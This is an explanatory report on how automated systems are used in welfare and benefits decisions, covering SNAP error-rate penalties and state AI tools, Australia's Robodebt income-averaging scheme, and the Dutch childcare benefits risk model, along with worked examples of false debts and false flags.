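# How AI systems in welfare and benefits decisions should expose uncertainty and support appeals

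## Benefits decisions, the systems used in them, and the routes of review

Public agencies pay benefits to people who are out of work, ill, disabled, raising children on a low income or short of money for food. For each claim, the agency decides whether the person qualifies and for how much, and it may check months later that it paid the right amount. Agencies have used computers for part of this work for decades, first to apply the rules and compare records, and more recently to estimate which cases contain mistakes and to read documents. A wrong output in any of these tasks can leave a household without money for food, or with a demand to repay money it does not owe.

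The harm from a wrong output depends largely on what people can do about it. A caseworker who can see that the output rests on little evidence may ask for more before acting. A claimant who can find out why the agency made its decision has some chance of getting it changed. A person's practical ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it changed is usually called contestability.

### One claim from application to appeal

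The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) gives roughly 36 million people in the United States a monthly sum for groceries, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The federal government sets most of the rules and the states run the program. Suppose a woman who works irregular warehouse shifts applies for herself and her son.

Her application covers who lives with her, what she earns, and what she pays for rent and heating. The agency interviews her and gathers evidence, mostly pay stubs and bills, along with information from other agencies' records. A caseworker then checks whether she is eligible under the legal limits and calculates her benefit. Under SNAP, households are expected to spend 30% of their net income (income after certain deductions) on food, so each extra dollar of net income reduces the benefit by about 30 cents.

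States typically approve a household's benefits for six or 12 months (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026, *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*). A claimant with irregular shifts will see her hours change in that time, so she has to renew her claim, the agency may compare her reported wages with her employer's filings, and an auditor may select her case for a full review. If the agency concludes that it paid too much, it can raise an overpayment debt against her. Households typically have to repay even when the mistake was not theirs, and Bergh and Rosenbaum attribute more than half of the overpaid dollars in fiscal 2023 to state agency errors. A claimant who disagrees with the agency's decision can appeal it.

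An adverse decision, which refuses, cuts, suspends or claws back a benefit, can come at almost any of these stages. Most mistakes involve routine facts. The West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *April 2025 Report* (2025) lists earned income, the utility allowance and household composition as the top three causes of error in the state's active SNAP cases. Some errors came from households misreporting their income or utility costs, and others from the agency's miscalculations.

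### Legal rules, predictions and four kinds of system

To decide whether a claimant's income is below the limit, a caseworker applies a legal rule to facts. Once the facts are settled, the question has a right answer, and the caseworker can show how they reached it by citing the income, the limit and the regulation. Any remaining doubt is about the facts, such as which month the pay was for or whether the claimant's brother lives with her, or about what the rule means.

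A model that predicts whether a claimant's case contains an error relies on data from other people's cases. If it gives her case a 30% chance of error and its probabilities are accurate, about 30 in 100 cases with that score contain an error. The score does not show whether hers is one of them. It may be a good reason to review her file, but it cannot be a reason to refuse her claim, because no rule makes eligibility depend on whether a claimant resembles people whose claims were wrong.

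Agencies use software for both sorts of question. A rule engine is a program that holds the benefit rules as code. It takes the recorded facts and produces a determination and an amount, such as "eligible, $212 a month". The same facts always give the same result. This makes a rule engine easy to check, but it also means that a wrongly coded rule produces the same mistake for everyone it applies to.

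Data matching compares the records of different agencies to find discrepancies. For example, a claimant may have reported $1,400 in income for March while her employer reported $1,900. The match does not establish which record is right, or whether both are right for slightly different periods, so the agency has to check. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the state's unemployment system MiDAS, launched in 2013, flagged any discrepancy, however small, as fraud and averaged people's income instead of looking at individual paychecks. The state charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation in two years. Its auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

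A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a case is to contain an error or fraud, expressed as a number or a place in a queue. Nevada buys monthly scores from the software company SAS, which ranks the state's SNAP determinations by the likelihood of error and the dollars at stake, so that staff can start with the highest-ranked cases. Researchers have used simulations to study how best to pick SNAP cases for review.

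Language models can produce text from a case file, such as a summary or a list of apparent inconsistencies for a caseworker to look into. Other tools do not use the case file. Government Executive (2026) describes one that takes a caseworker's policy question, for example about a change in a client's income, and returns a plain-language answer with cited sources and suggested next steps. The caseworker still decides eligibility. Language models pose a particular hazard because they can write false statements as fluently as true ones, and a reader cannot tell them apart without opening the underlying document.

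Real products mix these types. Michigan's SNAP case reader, for instance, combines AI with rules-based indicators. A caseworker who sees only "flagged" may not know whether a rule failed, two records didn't match or a model classified the case as unusual, and each calls for a different response.

### Three errors and who pays for them

A false denial is an adverse decision against someone who was entitled to the benefit. The household loses the money at once, and the agency saves it. The error goes undetected unless the claimant complains or an auditor picks the case. With an overpayment, the government loses money first, but the household bears the loss when the agency asks for the money back, often long after the family has spent it. An underpayment costs the household a little every month, and a claimant who does not know the formula may never notice.

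These errors trade off against each other. An agency that demands one more document will stop some overpayments but will also turn away some people who qualify and cannot produce it. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Arizona apparently denied applicants who could not document who lived in their household, even where nobody had reason to doubt them, and that SNAP participation there fell by more than half in ten months. Arizona has since reversed the policy. The fall has several causes, including new federal eligibility limits and the state's layoffs of hundreds of eligibility workers, so not every lost household should be counted as a false denial. Still, so large a fall is hard to explain by the new limits alone. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which published the analysis, also campaigns against the cuts.

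### The ladder of review

Suppose the agency decides that the warehouse worker earned too much in March and owes $180. Her options depend on a few protections that most developed welfare systems provide under various names.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a case. An applicant normally has to show that she qualifies for a benefit, but an agency that claims she owes a debt should have to prove it. In practice, Australia's Robodebt scheme reversed the burden of proof for debts. Notice is the letter or message that gives her the decision, the reasons for it and instructions for challenging it. If the reasons are too vague, she cannot tell which fact to correct.

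In an internal reconsideration, the agency reviews its own decision. This is quick and cheap, but the second official may well start from the same file and the same computer output. In a merits review, the reviewer considers the facts afresh and can substitute a new decision, so new evidence such as a pay stub can decide the case. In SNAP, this is called a fair hearing. Judicial review is narrower. A court considers whether the agency acted lawfully and, if it did not, usually sends the case back rather than calculating the benefit itself.

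Later stages of review do little good if the earlier ones are missing. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, said in a story carried by Route Fifty that people accused by MiDAS could get a human to review their case only by appealing to an administrative law judge. At that point nobody could explain the system's determinations, which in her view made the human review meaningless. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused of fraud, added that some claimants have no computer or cannot meet the tight deadlines.

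### The SNAP error rate and what it leaves out

In July 2025 Congress attached a very large sum of money to one measure of error in SNAP. Each state draws a quality control sample, a random sample of cases that auditors investigate in full. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), a guide from the association of state human services agencies, puts it at about 1,000 cases per state per year. Auditors rebuild the correct benefit for each sampled month, using interviews and independent checks that an ordinary caseworker has no time for. The payment error rate is then

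(dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) ÷ dollars issued.

The two kinds of error are added together, not offset against each other. Auditors disregard discrepancies of up to $58 a month, the current limit. Because the benefit changes by 30 cents for each dollar of net income, a mistake of just under $200 in monthly net income is enough to exceed that limit.

The national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). Bergh and Rosenbaum break this down into 9.28% overpaid and 1.33% underpaid. Most of the errors are honest mistakes by claimants, caseworkers and programmers, so the rate is not a measure of fraud. APHSA points out that a case can be correct when it is approved, and a reviewer can still find an error months later using information the caseworker lacked.

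Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, states with high payment error rates must start paying a share on 1 October 2027. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) lists the shares: 5% of benefits for states with error rates from 6% to just under 8%, 10% for those from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% for those at 10% or above. States with rates above 13.32% get a temporary exemption. Based on fiscal 2025 error rates, 35 states would have to pay.

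Because the bands have sharp edges, a small difference in a state's rate can greatly change its bill. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that Michigan's rate of 9.89% would cost it about $300 million a year, so each band is worth about $150 million to that state. A sample of 1,000 cases cannot reliably measure such small differences. A simple proportion of 6% estimated from 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. The dollar-weighted rate behaves somewhat differently, but it should not be expected to be precise to a tenth of a point. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that random chance alone will make states' bills swing considerably from year to year.

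The larger problem is that the payment error rate omits wrongful denials. Federal rules provide for two samples, one of active cases and one of "negative" cases, in which the state denied, ended or suspended benefits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C*, 2023), only the findings on active cases go into the rate. The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, notes that a state that turned down every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero (FRAC, 2026).

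Negative cases have a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate. The national rate was 44% in fiscal 2022 and 43.81% in fiscal 2024; Michigan's was 49.83% in the 2024 table in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. As the Service defines it, the rate covers wrongful denials and also correct denials that had an unclear or late notice or were reached through a faulty procedure. The Federal Register (2023) dates this combined measure to fiscal 2012, when reviewers began to check procedure as well as outcome. Because the rate includes correct denials, FRAC is mistaken to read a figure above 50% as meaning that a state wrongfully denied or cut off more than half of the eligible people concerned. The rate also misses some wrongful denials, as FRAC observes. When an applicant cannot get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the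 state records a proper denial for "failure to complete interview".

States clearly have a stronger financial incentive to avoid payment errors than to avoid false denials. A false denial adds nothing to a state's payment error rate, and once the cost share begins, it will also reduce the benefits that a paying state has to help fund. States with a high case and procedural error rate have to file corrective plans, but Bergh and Rosenbaum find no comparable financial penalty, and in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses for good performance on that measure.

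*Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill on 6 December 2026 that would delay the cost share until fiscal 2030. Supporters hoped for a vote before the end of the year, according to MPR News' *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026). Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Turman (2026) argues against any delay in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* because it would let high-error states keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits. States can improve, as New Jersey did when it cut its error rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year. But the fiscal 2025 figures mostly reflect decisions that states made before the law passed, so the new penalty cannot have caused much of that improvement.

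### The tools that states bought

States bought AI systems before they knew whether the date would hold. Rebecca Plevin reported on the purchases for Proof News in November 2026. Blake takes many of the details from her report, which Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) discusses. The cost estimates in the table are Bergh and Rosenbaum's.

| State | Error rate, fiscal 2025 | Estimated state share, fiscal 2028 | Tool |
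|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 9.89% | 10%, about $300 million | MiCARA, which checks cases before approval |
| Nevada | 6.22% | 5%, about $50 million | SAS risk scores, about $1 million |
| West Virginia | 6.69% | 5%, about $30 million | The same SAS product, nearly $900,000; fully operational by early 2027 |

Nevada's tool would pay for itself if it raised the state's chance of getting below the 6% threshold in a single year by two percentage points, so a state can reasonably buy it despite thin evidence. SAS reports that Nevada's caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. Over a year, that would be roughly 0.16% of the state's benefits, less than the 0.22 points by which Nevada misses the threshold. The company's announcement does not give the number of cases staff opened to find that money, or any underpayments they found. Nevada has stated that the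 system has not led to erroneous denials or delays.

Michigan's figures are harder to interpret because accounts of the same testimony differ. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a state senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the tool had carried out 17,500 case reads in three months. Blake sets that total beside $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per read. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* ties the $150,000 to about 1,500 reads, or $100 per read. Knezek also described the targeted cases both as those most likely to produce a payment error and as those "most likely for fraud", which are very different things. The department told reporters that the tool uses Google's Vertex AI, but that platform supports generative AI and other machine learning models, so it is unclear which type reads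 the cases.

In all three states, officials say that the tools help caseworkers and that caseworkers still make the decisions. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) found that other states were adopting AI too, and that advocates saw little evidence of safeguards. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases. In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, filed a public records request about the tool. Its attorney Phil Mayer wanted to know what evidence the department had that the tool worked, and whether it made more mistakes when applications were complicated or came from people whose first language is not English.

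## Robodebt: how an average income was treated as proof of debt

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still decide what happens to the cases their new tools flag. Australia once had a similar process, in which staff checked mismatches between welfare and tax records before asking anyone for money. In 2015 its government kept the record matching but set out to remove most of the checking. The resulting scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, ran until November 2019. The government later repaid or cancelled about A$1.75 billion in debts.

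There was no machine learning in it. The software compared two figures and did a division. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks it a stretch even to call this automated decision-making, since the government did little more than automate an existing process and withdraw the people who used to investigate. (Terry Carney is a law professor who ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member, so he is a participant in the story as well as a historian of it.)

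The department treated an unchecked discrepancy as proof of a debt. An agency using newer software could make the same mistake with a risk score or a language model's summary of a file, and claimants would have just as much trouble disproving the debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under Commissioner Catherine Holmes, published the fullest account in its *Report* (2023). A post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reprints the report's overview chapter.

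### From a tax record to a debt

Australia assesses these benefits by the fortnight, and recipients report what they earned in each one. Employers report pay to the tax office for the whole year or part of it. Before 2015 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments through its agency Centrelink, compared the two and chose about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. DHS could raise a debt only after this review.

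The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three past tax years, starting with 2010–11. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure. That estimate was optimistic because, as the Royal Commission points out, the files that staff had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

Under the new process, DHS sent the recipient a letter about the employer's figure and told them to confirm or correct it online. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letter so that people would have to use the website. If a person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. In any fortnight where this average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the system treated the person as overpaid and DHS claimed the money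 back, often with a 10% penalty.

Agreeing with the letter was no safer. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed that they had earned the stated amount that year, but nobody warned them that DHS would then average it.

To disagree, people needed evidence that many no longer had. DHS's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking about pay from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed. Many letters went to old addresses, or to online accounts that former recipients had stopped checking. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have predicted that averaging, supposedly the fallback, would become the usual method. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

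The Royal Commission calculated from the pilot's results that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate (excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). DHS went ahead without a proper evaluation. In September 2016 it moved from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week.

Collection was also largely automatic. If a current recipient had not agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days, DHS began withholding part of their benefit. For former recipients, it could use debt collectors, seize tax refunds and bar people from leaving the country. Some people first learned of the debt when a collector called them.

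### A false debt, worked through

Suppose a woman can receive A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (These rates are invented and simpler than the real ones.) If she earns *y* dollars in a fortnight, her entitlement is

B(y) = 500 − 0.5 × (y − 100), for y between 100 and 1,100.

Below that range she gets the full A$500, and above it she gets nothing.

A claimant is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, reports no earnings and receives A$500 in benefits each fortnight. She then finds a job at A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Every payment she received was correct. At the end of the year, her employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office and gives the whole year as the period of employment. The system divides this by 26 and gets an average income of A$1,000 a fortnight.

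| | Actual earnings | Correct benefit | Averaged earnings | Benefit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnights 1–13 | A$0 | A$500 | A$1,000 | A$50 |
| Fortnights 14–26 | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$50 |

The averaged figures imply that she should have received A$50 in each of the first 13 fortnights, so DHS concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 each time. The false debt is 13 × 450 = A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. She could also have claimed A$50 in each later fortnight, according to the same averages, but crediting her with that money would still leave a debt of A$5,200.

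The error arises because her benefit reaches zero at A$1,100, so the last A$900 of each A$2,000 she earned didn't reduce it further. Averaging moves that money back to fortnights when she earned nothing, where it does reduce her benefit. If a person's earnings always stay between A$100 and A$1,100, the errors cancel out over the year, as long as the department offsets underpayments against overpayments. Averaging can also hide a small real overpayment by spreading earnings over more fortnights, because the first A$100 in each is exempt. The large false debts go to people who earned nothing for part of the year and then found decent work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that students were also exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

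An exact start date from the employer would have prevented this debt, but employers did not have to give anything more precise than the tax year. It was also impossible to tell from the annual total whether she had done anything wrong, because the tax record would look the same if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while claiming for half the year. In that case, the A$5,850 debt would be real.

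### Why the debts were unlawful

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on their actual income in each fortnight. The policy aimed to support people when they needed it. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for policy, warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the Act. Separate policy advice added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

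The warning reached Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, in a February 2015 briefing, which recorded DSS's view that the plan would need new legislation. He signed the briefing and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. But by 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that the plan needed no legislation. It left out averaging and said that the way DHS assessed income would not change, an assurance the Royal Commission found to be false.

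An average is evidence of a person's income in a particular fortnight only if other evidence shows that their earnings were steady. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, reports that DHS's own figures showed stable earnings for fewer than one in ten clients. In most cases, then, the average was not evidence that the person owed the amount claimed.

The burden of proof also mattered because DHS was asking people to disprove debts for which it had no real evidence. Asking them to respond to such evidence would have been reasonable, but DHS instead treated silence or a missing payslip as enough to establish a debt. It had even less basis for the penalty, which it could lawfully charge only if it showed that the person had failed to report a change in income. Officials seem simply to have inferred this failure from the average.

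The government's legal position became untenable in 2019 after two people went to the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised DHS in March that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS recalculated the debt from other evidence and reduced it to nil, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who replied in September that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings were steady over exactly the period the employer had reported.

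The government then settled the second case, Amato, so the court did not have to hear a full defence of averaging. On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies declared that averaged tax information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. A week earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

### How many people, and how much money

Carney counts 794,000 debts, averaging about A$2,200 each, against 526,000 people. Smaller counts mostly leave out people who never paid. The Royal Commission's figure of 381,000 covers people who had paid and received refunds, A$746 million in all. Canberra Daily's figure of almost 400,000 appears to refer to the same group. The government presumably cancelled the remaining people's debts before collecting anything. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*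 gives a figure of more than 440,000 but doesn't define it.

The cost of Robodebt has risen to about A$2.4 billion. According to The Independent, this includes A$1.76 billion in refunded and cancelled debts, A$112 million in earlier damages, and A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in a September 2025 settlement, plus the costs of that settlement. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026.

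Carney calls all 794,000 debts false. That goes a little further than the Royal Commission, which accepted that some recipients had been overpaid but could not tell how many, or whether the sums justified the cost of recovering them. All the debts were unproven, and an unknown number were also for the wrong amount. The Royal Commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after DHS claimed debts from them. Those deaths led at most to reviews of the individual cases and did not prompt either department to review how it was raising debts.

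### Why correct rulings did not stop the scheme

A recipient could take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed decisions on their merits, free of charge and with little formality. But Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 (0.05%) reached the tribunal.

The debt notices did not explain the calculation, which people had to understand before they could contest the debt. People also had to go through two internal reviews before they could appeal to the tribunal, although the law did not require one of them. DHS also delayed or avoided making the formal decision that people needed for that appeal. People could not count on the internal reviews to apply the tribunal's decisions. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a significant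 2017 ruling against these debts.

Those who did reach the tribunal often won. Carney gave the first of his five rulings against averaging in March 2017. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which tribunal members were not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate and 114 in which they accepted averaging, according to the Canberra Times. The Commission found that the 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law. Carney counts about 210 adverse rulings, apparently because he includes only those that found the scheme itself unlawful. Even counting all 545 cases, the tribunal reviewed fewer than one in 1,400 debts.

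When a tribunal ruled against DHS, the department followed the ruling in that case, for instance by obtaining better evidence of the person's income, but went on averaging other people's incomes. DSS had a legal duty to apply its policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and under the departments' own arrangements DHS should have referred significant rulings to DSS so that it could consider an appeal. Neither department appealed any of these adverse rulings.

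An appeal by the government would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where hearings and rulings were public. First-tier hearings were private and their decisions unpublished, so someone preparing a case in 2018 could not look up the cases that others had won in 2017. Carney thinks the government deliberately did not appeal, to avoid a ruling it would have had to apply to everybody. The Federal Court judge who approved the first class action settlement in 2021 thought the hardship was avoidable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes his observation that the government could have heeded the tribunal or, if it disagreed, appealed and got a final answer.

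The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was another chance to stop the scheme. When the office asked about the legal basis for averaging, DSS first gave it new, favourable legal advice that cited no legislation or case law. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials produced the 2014 warning along with a false explanation of how DHS had since dealt with it. In the April 2017 report, the Ombudsman left out the question of legality and was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers and officials then cited the report against their critics for years.

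In 2018 an article by Carney, together with another tribunal ruling, finally led DSS to consult an outside law firm. In August the firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it, and DHS kept using averages for another 15 months.

### Software, officials and ministers

Researchers largely agree on what went wrong but disagree about the causes. In Carney's survey of the literature, information systems specialists emphasise faulty software development and the exclusion of users from the design. Others, such as Paul Henman, deny that Robodebt was a failure of technology and blame public service culture.

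The Royal Commission found that the software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and that it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Nobody had tested the screens with recipients. But flawless software would still have produced the A$5,850 debt in the example above, because the debt came from the decision to accept an average as proof, which was made before the online system. In a manual version that DHS ran in 2015, staff also relied on the tax data whenever a person did not respond.

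Automation greatly increased the damage. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and the new system sent that many letters in a week. It also removed the step where an official might have noticed that a debt made no sense. A Centrelink whistleblower alleged in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. The projected savings depended on using fewer staff, so the technology and the management decisions are hard to treat as separate causes.

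The Royal Commission described officials who went to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and it found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. It also assigned blame beyond officials, finding, for example, that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew in 2017 that inaccurate debt notices were going out. Its recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The New Daily (2024) reported that the NACC had declined to investigate because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence.

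The NACC did investigate after all, and in March 2026 it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and the former DHS secretary Kathryn Campbell. It did not refer anyone for prosecution. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* quotes the NACC's explanation that there was too little admissible evidence, because key admissions made during the investigation could not be used in criminal proceedings.

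The findings have not ended the argument over ministers' responsibility. The NACC attributed Morrison's failure to realise that his advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, and he took this as confirmation that officials were to blame. Australia's Labor government had already stated in its response to the Royal Commission that ministers of the former government bore ultimate responsibility. The NACC's finding is compatible with that statement, because the NACC was deciding whether particular acts met the legal definition of corrupt conduct. A minister whose conduct does not meet that definition can still be responsible for a scheme that he took to Cabinet after signing a briefing that warned it needed new legislation.

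## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: how a risk score became a suspicion

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which unfolded in many of the same years, involved machine learning. The algorithm only chose which applications officials would check, though people often say it accused parents of fraud. Its use of nationality was unlawful, but the ruinous debts came from the rules officials applied, and many of the families' applications never went through the algorithm.

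The Netherlands reimburses working and studying parents for part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for some low earners. The tax authority's benefits division, Toeslagen, pays in advance, before checking the facts, and settles the final amount after the year ends. An error can therefore leave parents in debt, and the poorest families can owe the most because they receive the most.

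### How the model scored an application

In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits described the "risk classification model" (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). From April 2013 to November 2019, the model ran every month, separately for childcare benefit and rent benefit. It scored each draft decision from 0 to 1 for the risk that the application contained an error. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring new claims and changes to existing claims as they had time for.

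Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model compared the two groups on several dozen indicators, such as income, number of children, existing benefit debts, and the distance from home to the childcare provider. If errors were more common beyond 10 kilometres, for instance, it could set a threshold at that distance and raise the score of any application above it. Other indicator values lowered the score.

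The results of these checks, along with results from some randomly chosen applications, became new training examples for the model. This kind of feedback can train a model to detect the wrong thing. If officials stopped a benefit because a parent had not sent a document, and staff then recorded the case as "incorrect", the model would have learned to pick out parents who struggle with paperwork.

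Most scores were low, with an average of 0.05 and more than 90% of applications below 0.2. An employee told the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications, according to its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The usual monthly number must have been higher, because the benefits agency later counted 26,054 childcare selections from 2014 to 2019, or more than 350 a month.

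### Dutch nationality, yes or no

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. Dual nationals counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. On a scorecard from May 2018, one answer (presumably "no") was worth 8 points and the other −1.

Toeslagen included the nationality indicator partly because of a fraud case in which a gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Its staff also had the impression that non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes. But a foreign parent's entitlement depends on living lawfully in the Netherlands, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no indicator for this in the model. In July 2020 it concluded that using nationality was discriminatory, and also unlawful because less intrusive means were available.

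Toeslagen had already dropped the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018. Its weight had fallen as the model received more correct applications from non-Dutch parents. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën suggests that clearer guidance, some of it in other languages, may have reduced these parents' errors. Another possibility is that the link between nationality and errors was exaggerated from the start, because the first examples came mostly from files that officials had chosen to check.

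Removing nationality did not make the model neutral. The 1,000 highest childcare scores included disproportionate numbers of single parents, non-Dutch parents and families with incomes below €20,000. Low-income families receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but the minister could not rule out bias.

### What the official saw

The official who received a selected application saw neither its risk score nor the reason for its selection. Hiding the score had the advantage of reducing automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output against other evidence. Hiding the reason did more harm, because the official had to test the whole application against the legal requirements and the parent could not find out what was supposed to be wrong. An official who knows that the distance to the nursery raised the score can ask about that and close the file. Toeslagen later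 piloted a replacement system for rent benefit applications in which officials know the reason for a selection and tell the claimant.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes selection as immediately suspending a parent's benefit. According to the minister's more specific account, new claimants had to wait for their first payment, sometimes for months, while existing claimants kept receiving the old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested. The greater danger was that the official could later wrongly cut or stop the benefit if a parent did not send the documents or Toeslagen failed to record them properly.

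The benefits agency's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives the results of the 26,054 childcare selections. Officials stopped the benefit in 39% of cases, cut it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. Parents sent no documents in response to 7,946 of the 18,306 request letters. The law required a reminder before officials stopped a benefit, but in 6,699 of the 10,181 stops they had sent a request and no reminder. Some of the stops were the parents' own choice. An unknown part of the 63% of cases stopped or cut therefore reflects unanswered letters rather than errors in the application, so the figure can't be read as the model's accuracy.

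### Why a flag is no finding

A model can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 recipients have serious errors in their claims. A model flags 80% of the claims with serious errors, but also 10% of the rest. It then flags 1,600 claims that have serious errors and 9,800 that don't, so about 86% of the flagged claims are flagged wrongly.

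| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 11,400 flags are right, or 14%. The false alarms dominate because there are 49 times as many claims without serious errors as with them. If *p* is the share of claims with serious errors, *s* the share of those that the model catches and *f* the share of the others that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

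*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half of the flags in this example to be right, the model could wrongly flag at most 1,600 of the 98,000 other claims, or about 1.6% instead of 10%.

The flag is still useful for choosing which files to check. A flagged claim has a 14% chance of containing a serious error, compared with 2% for a claim picked at random. Officials who checked 11,400 claims at random would find only about 228 serious errors.

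An agency that checks only the highest scores, as Toeslagen did, can get a higher proportion of correct flags but will miss more errors. The Dutch model predicted errors of any kind, so even a correct flag would not have shown fraud. A 2024 parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud, as the benefits agency acknowledges in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

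### Small faults and full repayment

A check was dangerous because of how Toeslagen applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare fees themselves. If they paid late or slightly too little, or if a signature was missing from the contract, Toeslagen could reclaim the whole benefit.

Take a hypothetical mother whose childcare costs €12,000 a year and who is entitled to 90% of it, or €10,800. She should pay the remaining €1,200 but pays only €1,000. If Toeslagen recalculated her benefit from the €11,800 the provider received, she would be entitled to €10,620 and would have to repay €180. Under the strict reading, she is entitled to nothing and has to repay all €10,800.

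Parents could also lose the chance to repay in instalments if they were labelled as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Amnesty International reports that Toeslagen automatically applied this label to people it regarded as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000, without checking what they had intended. Officials applied it after 3,085 (12%) of the model's childcare selections but after fewer than 1% of its rent benefit selections. The agency thinks the debt threshold may explain the difference, since childcare debts are usually larger, in which case the label depended mostly on how much benefit a family had been receiving.

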